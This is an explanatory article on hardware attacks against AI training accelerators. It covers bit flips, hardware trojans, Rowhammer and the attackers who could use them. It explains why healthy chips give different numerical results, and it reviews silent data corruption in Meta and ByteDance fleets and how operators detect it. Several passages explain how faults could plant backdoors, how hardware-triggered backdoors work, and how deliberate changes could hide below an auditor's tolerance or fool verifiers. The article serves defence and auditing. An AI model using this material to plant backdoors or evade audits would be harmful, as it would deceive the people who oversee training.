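# Hardware Attacks on AI Training Accelerators and How to Detect Them

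## How training accelerators work and who could tamper with them

Hardware attacks on AI training deliberately manipulate the machines that train AI models, rather than the training data or the training program. These machines are accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An attacker might alter a chip's circuits before it leaves the factory. Someone with access later might rewrite its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip or board, or disturb the chip while it is running so that it produces a wrong number.

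A fault is a wrong value or skipped operation caused by the hardware, whether by accident or through an attack. Engineers call it silent data corruption if it raises no error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) separates transient faults, such as a bit that flips when a particle strikes the chip, from permanent faults, which come from manufacturing defects or wear and may appear only at certain temperatures or voltages. Attacks divide in roughly the same way, since a circuit altered in the factory behaves like a permanent fault and an outside disturbance behaves like a transient one. Engineers can't tell from a wrong value alone whether an accident or an attack caused it, so much of the evidence about what an attack on training could do comes from studies of accidents.

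### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training language models on GPU clusters, divides the cycle into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. A single layer of the network is enough to show how these steps work.

In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and passes the result, $y = Wx$, to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, a loss function compares the model's prediction with the right answer and expresses the difference as one number, the loss.

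The backward pass starts from the loss and goes back through the layers, computing gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given value changed slightly. If $d$ is the gradient for the layer's output, the gradient for its weights is $d\,x^T$, and the layer below receives $W^T d$. The optimizer then moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. In the simplest version, the new weight is $w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses both to compute each move.

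Large runs split the data among many chips, each with its own copy of the model. To keep the copies identical, the chips average their gradients before the optimizer step, in an operation called all-reduce. The averaging also spreads errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite a ByteDance warning that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every participating chip.

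At any moment these values sit in different places:

- The numbers in the middle of a calculation are in registers, next to the arithmetic units. An Nvidia H100 has 132 blocks of such units, each with a small, fast memory of its own, and a larger cache serves all of them.
- Weights, gradients, Adam's averages and the activations saved for the backward pass are in the main memory, outside the processor die. In most data-centre training chips this is HBM, which stacks memory dies beside the processor (80 GB on an H100, more than twice that on the newer B200). Workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR, separate memory chips on the same board.
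- Gradients and updated weights also travel over the links between chips and the network between machines.

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. In the common arrangement that Hugging Face describe, each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for a low-precision working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision "master" copy and 8 for the Adam optimizer's averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 112 GB before counting activations, too much for one H100, and one with 405 billion needs 6,480 GB, the full memory of 81 H100s. Operators often split this data among chips. Each chip then updates only its own share of the weights and sends the result to the others, which is another way an error on one chip can reach the whole run.

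Some of these places are better protected than others. Error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored values by adding extra bits that let memory repair or report a limited number of flipped bits. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that it cannot catch arithmetic mistakes.

### Floating-point numbers and the effect of one flipped bit

Accelerators store numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent (the power of two), and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, now the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 and 7, and the 32-bit FP32 has 8 and 23. Some recent runs use 8-bit FP8 formats, which have either 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits or 5 and 2.

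An ordinary FP16 number has the value

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times (1 + M/1024),$$

where $s$ is the sign bit and $E$ and $M$ are the exponent and mantissa bits, read as whole numbers. Take a weight of 0.5, which is $2^{-1}$. Its exponent field is 14, in binary 01110, and its mantissa is zero. Flip the top exponent bit and 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30. The weight is now $2^{15}$, or 32,768: a single bit has multiplied it by 65,536. Other flips in the same weight do much less.

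| Bit flipped in the FP16 weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Next exponent bit | 0.00195 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50049 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for BF16. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit $j$ multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1, provided the result is still finite. The same rule covers FP16, where the top exponent bit has $j = 4$ and the factor is $2^{16}$. In BF16 the top exponent bit has $j = 7$, and flipping it turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. But in either format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.0 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an invalid result that spreads through any later arithmetic that uses it.

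Nearly all gradients and most weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it can only enlarge them. Altenbernd and colleagues tested each bit position by using software to flip bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while a small language model with 60 million weights trained on one Nvidia L40S. Only flips in the exponent bits, not the sign or mantissa, had a measurable effect.

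### Errors that fade and errors that stay

During inference, when a finished model answers requests, the weights stay fixed. A wrong activation corrupts one answer, while a flipped weight keeps corrupting answers until someone reloads the model from storage. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, describes this as a main limitation of attacks at inference, since reloading the model removes a backdoor that exists only in working memory. Training repeatedly overwrites the weights, then saves the result. Later updates may erase an error, or they may build it into the saved model that everyone then loads.

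Whether an error fades or persists depends first on where it lands. A bit flip in the low-precision working copy of a weight distorts the current step, but the next update overwrites that copy with a fresh conversion from the master copy. A flip in the master copy persists because the optimizer only adds a small correction to the existing value. For errors in calculations, Tyagi and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong activation, which is used once and discarded, from a wrong weight gradient, which goes directly into the model's parameters.

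An error in the forward pass also affects the weight update, because the weight gradient, $d\,x^T$, depends on the activation $x$. Xia and colleagues simulated faults in two small language models and found that errors in the queries and keys (the values that determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others) barely changed the loss when they occurred but caused the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded.

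Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and its square, so a bad gradient also affects later steps. At the common settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, the average gradient keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the average square keeps 99.9%. Ten steps after a bad gradient, about 35% of its contribution to the average gradient is left. Its contribution to the average square takes about a thousand steps to fall as far. Because Adam divides by the root of that average, a very large error can almost stop the affected weight from changing during that time. Most runs also cap the overall size of the gradient, which limits the effect of one enormous value but shrinks every correct gradient in that step to nearly zero.

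Further training does not readily correct a badly wrong weight either. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the highest rate in the L40S experiments was 0.001. At that rate, a master weight that had jumped from 0.5 to 32,768 would need tens of millions of steps to return, but the planned schedule was 100,000 steps. If the only copy were in FP16, the weight would never return, because neighbouring FP16 values at that size are at least 16 apart and a correction of 0.001 would be lost to rounding.

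A weight of 32,768 would probably make the loss spike at once, and the operator would go back to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of the model. An attacker therefore has to avoid errors large enough to be noticed, but very small errors may have no lasting effect. Errors between these extremes do seem possible. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced wrong results. During pre-training, the loss stayed close to that of healthy machines while the weights drifted away from the correct ones. These faults were accidents, and different weights need not make a worse model, but an operator watching only the loss would have missed the faults.

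### Attackers by access

The people who could cause such errors on purpose differ mainly in what they can reach, and when.

| Attacker | What it could change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, supplier of circuit designs, or foundry | The circuits | The life of the chip |
| Distributor, or anyone else handling the goods in transit | Firmware, parts on the board, or the whole board by substitution | Until someone rewrites the firmware or replaces the part |
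| Data-centre operator | Firmware, voltage and clock speed, cabling, checkpoints | From a single operation (a voltage glitch) to the life of the model (an edited checkpoint) |
| Another customer on the same machine | Bits in shared physical memory | Until the program rewrites or reloads the value, or longer if training absorbs the error |
| Model supplier | The starting weights | As long as the weights stay in use, unless further training erodes the change |

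A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes a dishonest foundry or circuit supplier that tampers with the design before fabrication. The altered arithmetic units pass the honest designer's tests, then wear out early and make mistakes at inference. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), the dishonest party manufactures custom chips for small devices, and the customer may hand over its trained model for installation. The model looks clean under inspection and misbehaves only on the altered chip. Both attacks concern inference. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models and planted backdoors among the possible effects of a trojan in a GPU or TPU. To attack training, though, a foundry must fix the circuit long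 before anyone has chosen the model, data or program that will run on it, a constraint that the maker of a custom inference chip may not face. General damage therefore looks easier for the foundry to arrange than a specific backdoor.

A distributor receives the finished product, so it cannot change the circuits inside the die, but it can alter the surrounding board and the firmware. Attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity, firmware and settings, is most directly relevant to these changes.

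The data-centre operator has the widest access. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) lists clock and supply-voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers as physical ways to cause faults. It adds that training usually happens on servers with limited physical access, so an outsider would more likely need a remote method. The operator already has physical access. The 2025 survey also describes an earlier attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU extracted a whole model from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its machine. The attack stole the model without changing it, but it shows that an insider can get at this connection. An operator who can edit the training data or a checkpoint has little need for a voltage glitch, so hardware attacks appeal to insiders mainly when the customer checks the data, the code and the saved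 weights.

Another customer on the same machine starts with much less access. In Cai and colleagues' work, the attacker runs an ordinary program without special privileges and flips bits in the victim's weights through Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the rows next to it. They demonstrated the attack on real hardware during training, but the victim trained on a CPU rather than an accelerator, with weights in ordinary system memory. A run that uses every chip in its machines leaves no room for another customer, so this threat is greater for small jobs, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower task), than for the largest runs.

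A model supplier can attack without touching the hardware, by publishing a model with a flaw in its weights for others to build on. The supplier belongs on the list of possible attackers because the flaw can depend on the chip. The model might behave well on the hardware where people test it and badly on another kind. Fine-tuning all the weights tends to erode such a flaw, because a network gradually loses what its new training data does not reinforce.

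### What an attacker might want

Degrading a run takes the least skill. Almost any sufficiently large error in the right format can make training fail, cost more or produce a weaker model, and a deliberate fault can look the same as a defective chip. But a patient operator who sees the loss jump can restore a checkpoint and replace machines until the problem stops.

Planting a backdoor takes far more precision. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger. Breier and colleagues mention the common example of a classifier that reads a stop sign as "go straight" when the sign carries a certain pattern. The model must perform normally on every other input, or its owner will discard it. The attacker therefore has to change particular values in a particular direction while training keeps altering the weights. Until recently,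 most work avoided this difficulty by attacking finished models. Of the seven fault attacks that Breier and colleagues compared in 2021, only their own took place during training, and they assumed that the attacker could cause the necessary faults.

An attacker might also want to make results irreproducible, so that other tampering escapes an audit. This is more an inference from how audits work than a documented attack. The most direct check on a training run is recomputation, in which an auditor repeats part of the run, usually on other hardware, and compares the numbers. Ma and colleagues made this kind of comparison exact by fixing the order of every operation. They confirmed that all their healthy machines then gave identical results, so they could attribute any difference to faulty hardware.

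An attacker can spoil that exact agreement, for example by scattering small random errors through the run. The auditor then needs a tolerance, the largest numerical difference to accept as harmless, and deliberate changes below it will pass. The errors need not harm the model. They only have to look like ordinary numerical noise, which Altenbernd and colleagues say silent corruption sometimes does. If untampered chips already give different results for the same calculation, the attacker may not even have to add errors.

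## Why correct chips give different results

Healthy chips do give different results for the same calculation, mainly because floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 2 apart, so FP16 has no 2,049. The sum 2048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties picks the number whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 2,048. In FP16, therefore,

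$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

The chip has rounded every addition correctly in both cases. A large matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for each output, so there are far more possible orders to add them in. Thinking Machines Lab's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that shuffled and summed eight numbers 10,000 times and produced 102 different totals.

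*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) shows the effect on two common data-centre chips, the Nvidia A100 and H100. Each chip used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of all the entries in a 100 × 100 matrix filled with the value 0.01. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994, the closest FP32 number below 1, and the H100 returned 0.99999905, which is 16 FP32 steps below 1. Both chips were working correctly, but they ran different multiplication programs, which grouped the additions differently.

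### Where the differences come from

A GPU splits a long sum among many arithmetic units. It can combine the partial totals quickly by adding each one as soon as its unit finishes, which is called an atomic add. The order then depends on timing, so the same program can give two different results on the same chip. Thinking Machines Lab argue that this matters less for inference than people assume, because the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic adds. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical bit for bit. Atomic adds do occur in the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used program for attention (the step that relates the words in a text to each other), so timing is mainly a problem for training.

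Results can also differ between types of chip. A GPU runs each operation as a small program called a kernel. Nvidia's libraries contain many kernels for matrix multiplication, which split the sums in different ways, and select one to suit the chip and the size of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven multiplications through Nvidia's library in FP32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100, as reported in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. None of the seven gave identical results on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the output values differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

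Some software instead times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, which can make even a single chip inconsistent. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on one device, the search picked a different version for one of nine matrix sizes because the versions were almost equally fast.

Using the same order everywhere still wouldn't guarantee identical results. The GPU's ordinary arithmetic units follow IEEE 754, a published standard that specifies every bit of the result. But Nvidia's tensor cores, which do most matrix multiplication, cut off low-order bits when they line numbers up for addition, and the number of bits they keep differs between chip generations. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an FP16 example with four products that amount to 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. The tensor cores of an A100 return 0.0020, while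 those of an L40S return 0.

For people who use a model online, the main cause is batch size. An inference server processes several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Changing the batch size can change how the sums are split, so the same question can get a different answer an hour later, even though the server would give identical results for an identical batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the factor that makes outputs vary on a single GPU. In training, the operator normally fixes the batch size in advance.

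When a model is spread over several chips, they also have to add up their partial results. *TOPLOC* (2025), a method for checking inference, lists this among the causes of numerical deviation, along with the version of Nvidia's CUDA software and the attention implementation. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum of two partial results, since $a + b$ always equals $b + a$, but it can change the sum of three or more. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same limit in SGLang, an inference program, which could repeat its outputs exactly on one or two GPUs but for larger groups needed changes to the kernels that combine their results.

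How much this matters depends on the number format. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In FP32 the results agree. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is small enough to be rounded away.

| Source | Between runs on the same chips | Between types of chip |
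|---|---|---|
| Partial sums added as they finish | Varies | Varies |
| Choice of kernel | Normally fixed, but can vary if software picks by timing | Varies |
| Batch size | Varies with load on a shared server; normally fixed in training | Differs only if the operator changes it |
| Rounding inside tensor cores | Fixed | Varies between generations |
| Adding results from several chips | Can vary with three or more chips | Also depends on how many chips share the work |
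| Number format | Fixed by the program | Fixed by the program, but a coarser format enlarges every other difference |

### How far the differences spread

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same question should always get the same answer. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four models in 12 set-ups, using two or four A100 or L40S chips and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In one BF16 example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word onwards.

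With one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, over 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged in this way at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The model's score on those problems was much more stable than the text of its answers, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the 12 set-ups. On a harder test, the standard deviation was 9.15 points and the length of the answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. That test has only 30 problems, though, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

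Cooper and colleagues also found differences in newer measurements on single A100, L40S and H100 chips. In BF16, depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems got different answers on at least one pair of chips. Even on the same chip, up to 25% of repeated answers differed because the problems were in different batches.

They also explain why such small errors have such visible effects. At about 1% of positions in a text, the leading token is at most 10% more likely than the runner-up. Changing the chip in BF16 typically shifts that ratio by about 6%, which is enough to reverse some of the closest contests. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, an answer of $L$ tokens diverges with probability

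$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

Their figures imply a $p$ of very roughly 0.3% in BF16, at which 59% of 300-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token answers would diverge. The formula is only approximate, and in the typical case it predicted one and a half times the divergence they measured. It also implies that extra precision makes flips proportionally rarer but never rules them out.

Different inputs can look like hardware differences. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, one model automatically received the current date as part of its instructions, so tests that ran past midnight used different inputs. This alone produced apparent differences between GPUs in up to 37.6% of cases, until the researchers held the date constant. An auditor could also mistake a change in inputs for a difference in hardware.

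Measurements for training are narrower. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the backward pass of attention ten times with identical inputs on Nvidia H800 GPUs. The largest deviation in a gradient averaged 0.00049 when each word could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, and 0.00024 when it could attend to the whole text. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was exactly zero. They warn that such differences can accumulate, but they tested one operation rather than a whole training run, so their results don't show how much the final weights of two runs would differ.

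Differences during inference can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on them according to how well they score, so one changed token changes the training data. LMSYS report that two reinforcement-learning runs of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, produced identical curves. To achieve this, the developers had to fix the order of operations in both generation and training, as well as how the chips combine their results.

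### The cost of fixing the order

Deterministic kernels always add in the same order. According to Qiang and colleagues, this slows most of a training step only slightly, because large batches give the GPU enough parallel work without splitting individual sums. Attention's backward pass slows more, because many units contribute to the same gradient and, in deterministic mode, each must wait its turn to add its share. In FlashAttention-3, this reduces the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. Another approach avoids the shared additions by repeating some of the work, but it requires 40% more arithmetic, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

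Better scheduling recovers some of the lost speed. *DASH* staggers the work so that, as far as possible, different units add to different gradients at any one time. This made the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast on H800s, though one of its schedules was slightly slower than the original on the longest texts. Attention is only part of a transformer block (the repeated unit of a language model), so the average gain over a whole block was about 5%. The 37.9% is likewise the worst case for one operation, so a whole training run would slow down by less.

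In inference, the usual remedy is to make kernels batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one answer with batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS put the slowdown from that first version at 61.5% and reduced it to an average of 34.35% on an H200, with individual tests of its two faster versions ranging from 24% to 46%. It still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Operators can also enforce determinism selectively. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that generates text at normal speed, checks it against a deterministic calculation and redoes the parts that don't match. Most of the extra computation is then for requests that need repeatable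 answers.

None of these kernels gives the same results on an A100 and an H100. The order they fix may differ between types of chip, and the tensor cores round differently even when it doesn't. Yuan and colleagues reduced the differences by calculating in FP32, which doubles memory use and running time. Their second method saves memory by storing the weights in 16 bits while still calculating in FP32. When Cooper and colleagues tested it, at most 0.51% of problems got different answers on different chips.

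Cooper and colleagues fixed the order based only on the sizes of the matrices and used the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units instead of its tensor cores. All seven of their test multiplications then matched bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100, and whole tests ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with Yuan and colleagues' method. But the fix covers only the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its weights. Attention and normalisation (rescaling values between layers) can still differ. In one model, a tiny discrepancy in attention on the H100 grew through the later layers until it changed one token out of 381,426, though the final answer stayed the same. Cooper and colleagues haven't tested chips from other manufacturers.

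This method is probably too slow for training. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so slower arithmetic has a limited effect on overall speed. Training keeps the arithmetic units far busier, and Badash and colleagues say that tensor cores are at least ten times as fast as the ordinary units for some calculations. Parts of inference can therefore be made to match exactly across different types of chip, at reduced speed, but practical methods for training give exact matches only on the same type of chip.

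### Room for deliberate differences

An auditor who recomputes part of an H100 training run on A100s therefore needs a tolerance for small differences in the results, even if nobody has tampered with the run. An attacker who can estimate that tolerance knows how large a change will pass the audit.

Small changes can matter because an attacker can choose their direction. If ordinary rounding errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and their total after $N$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. If an attacker pushes a weight the same way at every step, the total change grows as $N$. Over 10,000 steps, with errors of equal size, the deliberate change would be about 100 times as large as the accidental one. This calculation is simplified, since in real training later updates may counteract the push and Adam rescales every gradient. Still, a tolerance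 that looks strict for one step may allow a large change over a whole run.

Badash and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that a malicious provider might use the variation between chips to hide harmful changes. They object to checks that accept any "small enough" difference because nobody has shown that such checks work against someone trying to beat them.

Attacks on finished models show that the concern is realistic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) studies verifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's classification. These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network runs in floating point. For instance, the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in FP32 but 1 in a 64-bit format. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences in precision or order of operations and change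 their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier the team tested. Möller and colleagues used differences between GPUs to build backdoors that activate depending on the type of chip.

An auditor can set the tolerance to zero if the rerun uses the same type of chip and the same software as the original, and every kernel in both runs is deterministic. Any mismatch then needs an explanation, though the cause may be a defective chip rather than an attack. The operator has to choose deterministic kernels, which are slower, before the original run starts, because an auditor can't later reconstruct the order in which thousands of units finished.

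## Silent errors observed in large training fleets

A mismatch can come from a defective chip rather than an attack, and defective chips are a regular problem in large training runs. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately reported silent data corruption in some of the ordinary processors (CPUs) in their data centres. Ma and colleagues cite both reports as finding that defects in individual devices cause such errors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 machines in Meta's fleet are affected. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a third party's summary of industry practice, attributes to Meta the same rate for modern accelerators, compared with one fault per million devices for errors caused by cosmic rays. These second-hand figures count affected devices, not errors, so they don't show how many errors to expect in a training run.

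### Counts from training runs

The Gemini team at Google, which trains on TPUs, estimated that silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks. Xia and colleagues describe this figure as an estimate, though later papers often repeat it as a count of actual events. According to Ma and colleagues, the team looked for errors by running scanners on spare machines and by repeating suspicious calculations exactly.

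During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta's Llama 3 job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta's Llama 3 report attributes six of those stops (1.4%) to silent data corruption. This count excludes any error that did not interrupt the job.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) give newer figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. They attribute 37 of its unexpected interruptions (5.5%) to numerical problems or silent corruption. Engineers noticed these when NaNs appeared or when the model did badly in evaluations, and traced all 37 to seven servers. Some investigations took several hours and others several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped in value by more than 10 million. The higher percentage doesn't show that silent errors are becoming more common, because this category is broader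 and the other causes of interruption changed too.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system ByteDance has used to search for errors that don't stop the job, by checking calculations while training continues. Training often calculates the same values twice, because recomputing an activation in the backward pass takes less memory than storing it. Aegis compares the two results. It also applies checksums to a sample of other calculations and repeats the suspicious ones before reporting an error. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss. Other checks during the same period found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that Aegis didn't cover.

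Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 were found because they disrupted training. The disruption often looked like a software bug. In one case, a GPU made a mistake while counting the tokens to send to each part of the model, and the program crashed some operations later at a correct line of code. In another, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and six had loss spikes, mostly at different steps. This inconsistency led the engineers to suspect the hardware. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they consider a defective chip.

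### Expected errors in one run

The Aegis figures give a rate per GPU:

$$\frac{18}{35{,}000{,}000} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ incidents per GPU-hour},$$

or about one incident every 1.9 million GPU-hours. The Llama 3 period of 54 days on 16,384 GPUs amounts to

$$16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24 \approx 21.2 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

Assume that ByteDance's rate also applies to Meta's chips and programs, which nobody has shown. The expected number of incidents is then

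$$21{,}200{,}000 \times 5.1 \times 10^{-7} \approx 11,$$

or one every five days. A run on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days (an assumed size) would have about 111, more than one a day.

The rate fell over time even at ByteDance. Aegis found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after operators had removed some of the bad GPUs. Applied to the Llama 3 period, the first-half rate gives about 16 incidents and the second-half rate about six. These figures count incidents, each of which can include many wrong values. If one incident in six causes a visible failure, as at ByteDance, about two of the 11 expected incidents would have caused one. Meta's six interruptions are more than that but of the same order of magnitude, which is reasonable agreement given the different chips, programs and ways of counting.

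### Training on machines known to be faulty

To measure how silent errors affect a model, Ma and colleagues trained on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some had passed at first and begun to fail after use in training. The paper's main text doesn't name the type of accelerator. Each faulty machine trained the same model on the same data as a healthy one, at the same time and with a fixed order of operations. The researchers compared the two machines at three levels, using models built like Meta's Llama 3 8B, but with half the layers when comparing single operations.

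**Single operations.** After every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a transformer layer), the researchers compared the outputs and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones, so that an error in one block couldn't affect the next. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the values from attention in the forward pass were wrong, while on the best of the 12 only a few values in a quadrillion were wrong, all in the backward pass. The errors tended to come in bursts. On one machine, the wrong values at one point were off by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value, though a relative error that large can be small in absolute terms if the correct value is close to zero.

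**Single updates.** For this comparison, the faulty machine completed a whole step without correction. The researchers then replaced its weights with the healthy machine's, so that every step began from the same point. They measured the error in the gradient as

$$\frac{\lVert g' - g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the correct gradient and $g'$ the faulty one. The largest value on any machine was 5.1%. All 15 machines now showed some error, including the three that had made none before. One machine that had rarely made errors in the first experiment made them at every step in this one. Ma and colleagues think that the constant comparisons in the first experiment had kept the accelerators less busy and so suppressed some of the errors.

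Without correction, the weights drifted over 2,500 steps of pre-training, but the loss showed no sign of it. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its weights drifted quickly too. On most machines the weights drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift and that training then magnifies it. An auditor therefore can't use the distance between two sets of final weights to judge how badly the hardware malfunctioned.

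The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty machines did about as well as those from a healthy machine. On one set, CosmosQA, the healthy machine's model scored 90.79%. Models from most faulty machines either gave the same answers as that model or differed on 4.5% to 6.2% of them, less than the 6.7% that changed when a healthy machine trained on the data in a different order. But three of the faulty machines had large loss spikes on CosmosQA. Two recovered, while the third had a spike near the end of training and produced a model that scored zero. The same machine produced ordinary scores on two other sets, so the damage depended on the task and the timing as well as the defect.

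These experiments probably overstate the effect one bad machine would have in a large run, because the faulty machine did all the work. In a large run, it would contribute only a small part of each averaged gradient. But 2,500 steps is short, and the absence of spikes in pre-training may not hold for longer runs or larger models. The sample also consists of machines that failed the provider's tests, and faulty machines that pass may behave differently.

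### How operators find bad chips

Operators test machines before putting them into service and between jobs. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study stresses the links and arithmetic units, then trains a small language model and compares the results with stored correct values. Meta uses a similar method to investigate suspected servers. Salpekar and colleagues repeat the same short training run on many individual servers, with every operation in a fixed order, and look for servers whose checkpoints differ from the rest.

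One round of tests before deployment isn't enough, because chips deteriorate. In Zheng and colleagues' records, only 25% of confirmed defects appeared during initial testing. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, and 40% after about a year. Tyagi and colleagues add that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests miss.

Tests often miss chips that are already defective. Zheng and colleagues compared how well existing methods detected GPUs they had confirmed to be defective.

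| Method | Share of confirmed defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a public stress test | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Stress tests with inputs chosen to provoke errors | 37.5% |
| Signs of failure in software logs | 17.5% |
| Loss and gradient size | 25% |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% |

The paper's own system, SDCHunter, detected all the defective GPUs, but this is a weak comparison because operators had used it to find and confirm those GPUs. In a separate test with artificial faults, it detected 91%.

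Lei and colleagues found a similar weakness in the GPU maker's diagnostics, which, despite running for hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines. Earlier work at ByteDance had put the detection rate at about 70%. Lei and colleagues say their rate was lower because the eight machines had already passed strict tests, which had removed the more obvious defects.

Many defects cause errors only in certain calculations. One of ByteDance's GPUs made mistakes in matrix multiplication only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job on it 50 times, only one run went wrong. Restarting a GPU can also hide a defect for a while. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, then produced silent errors again a month later.

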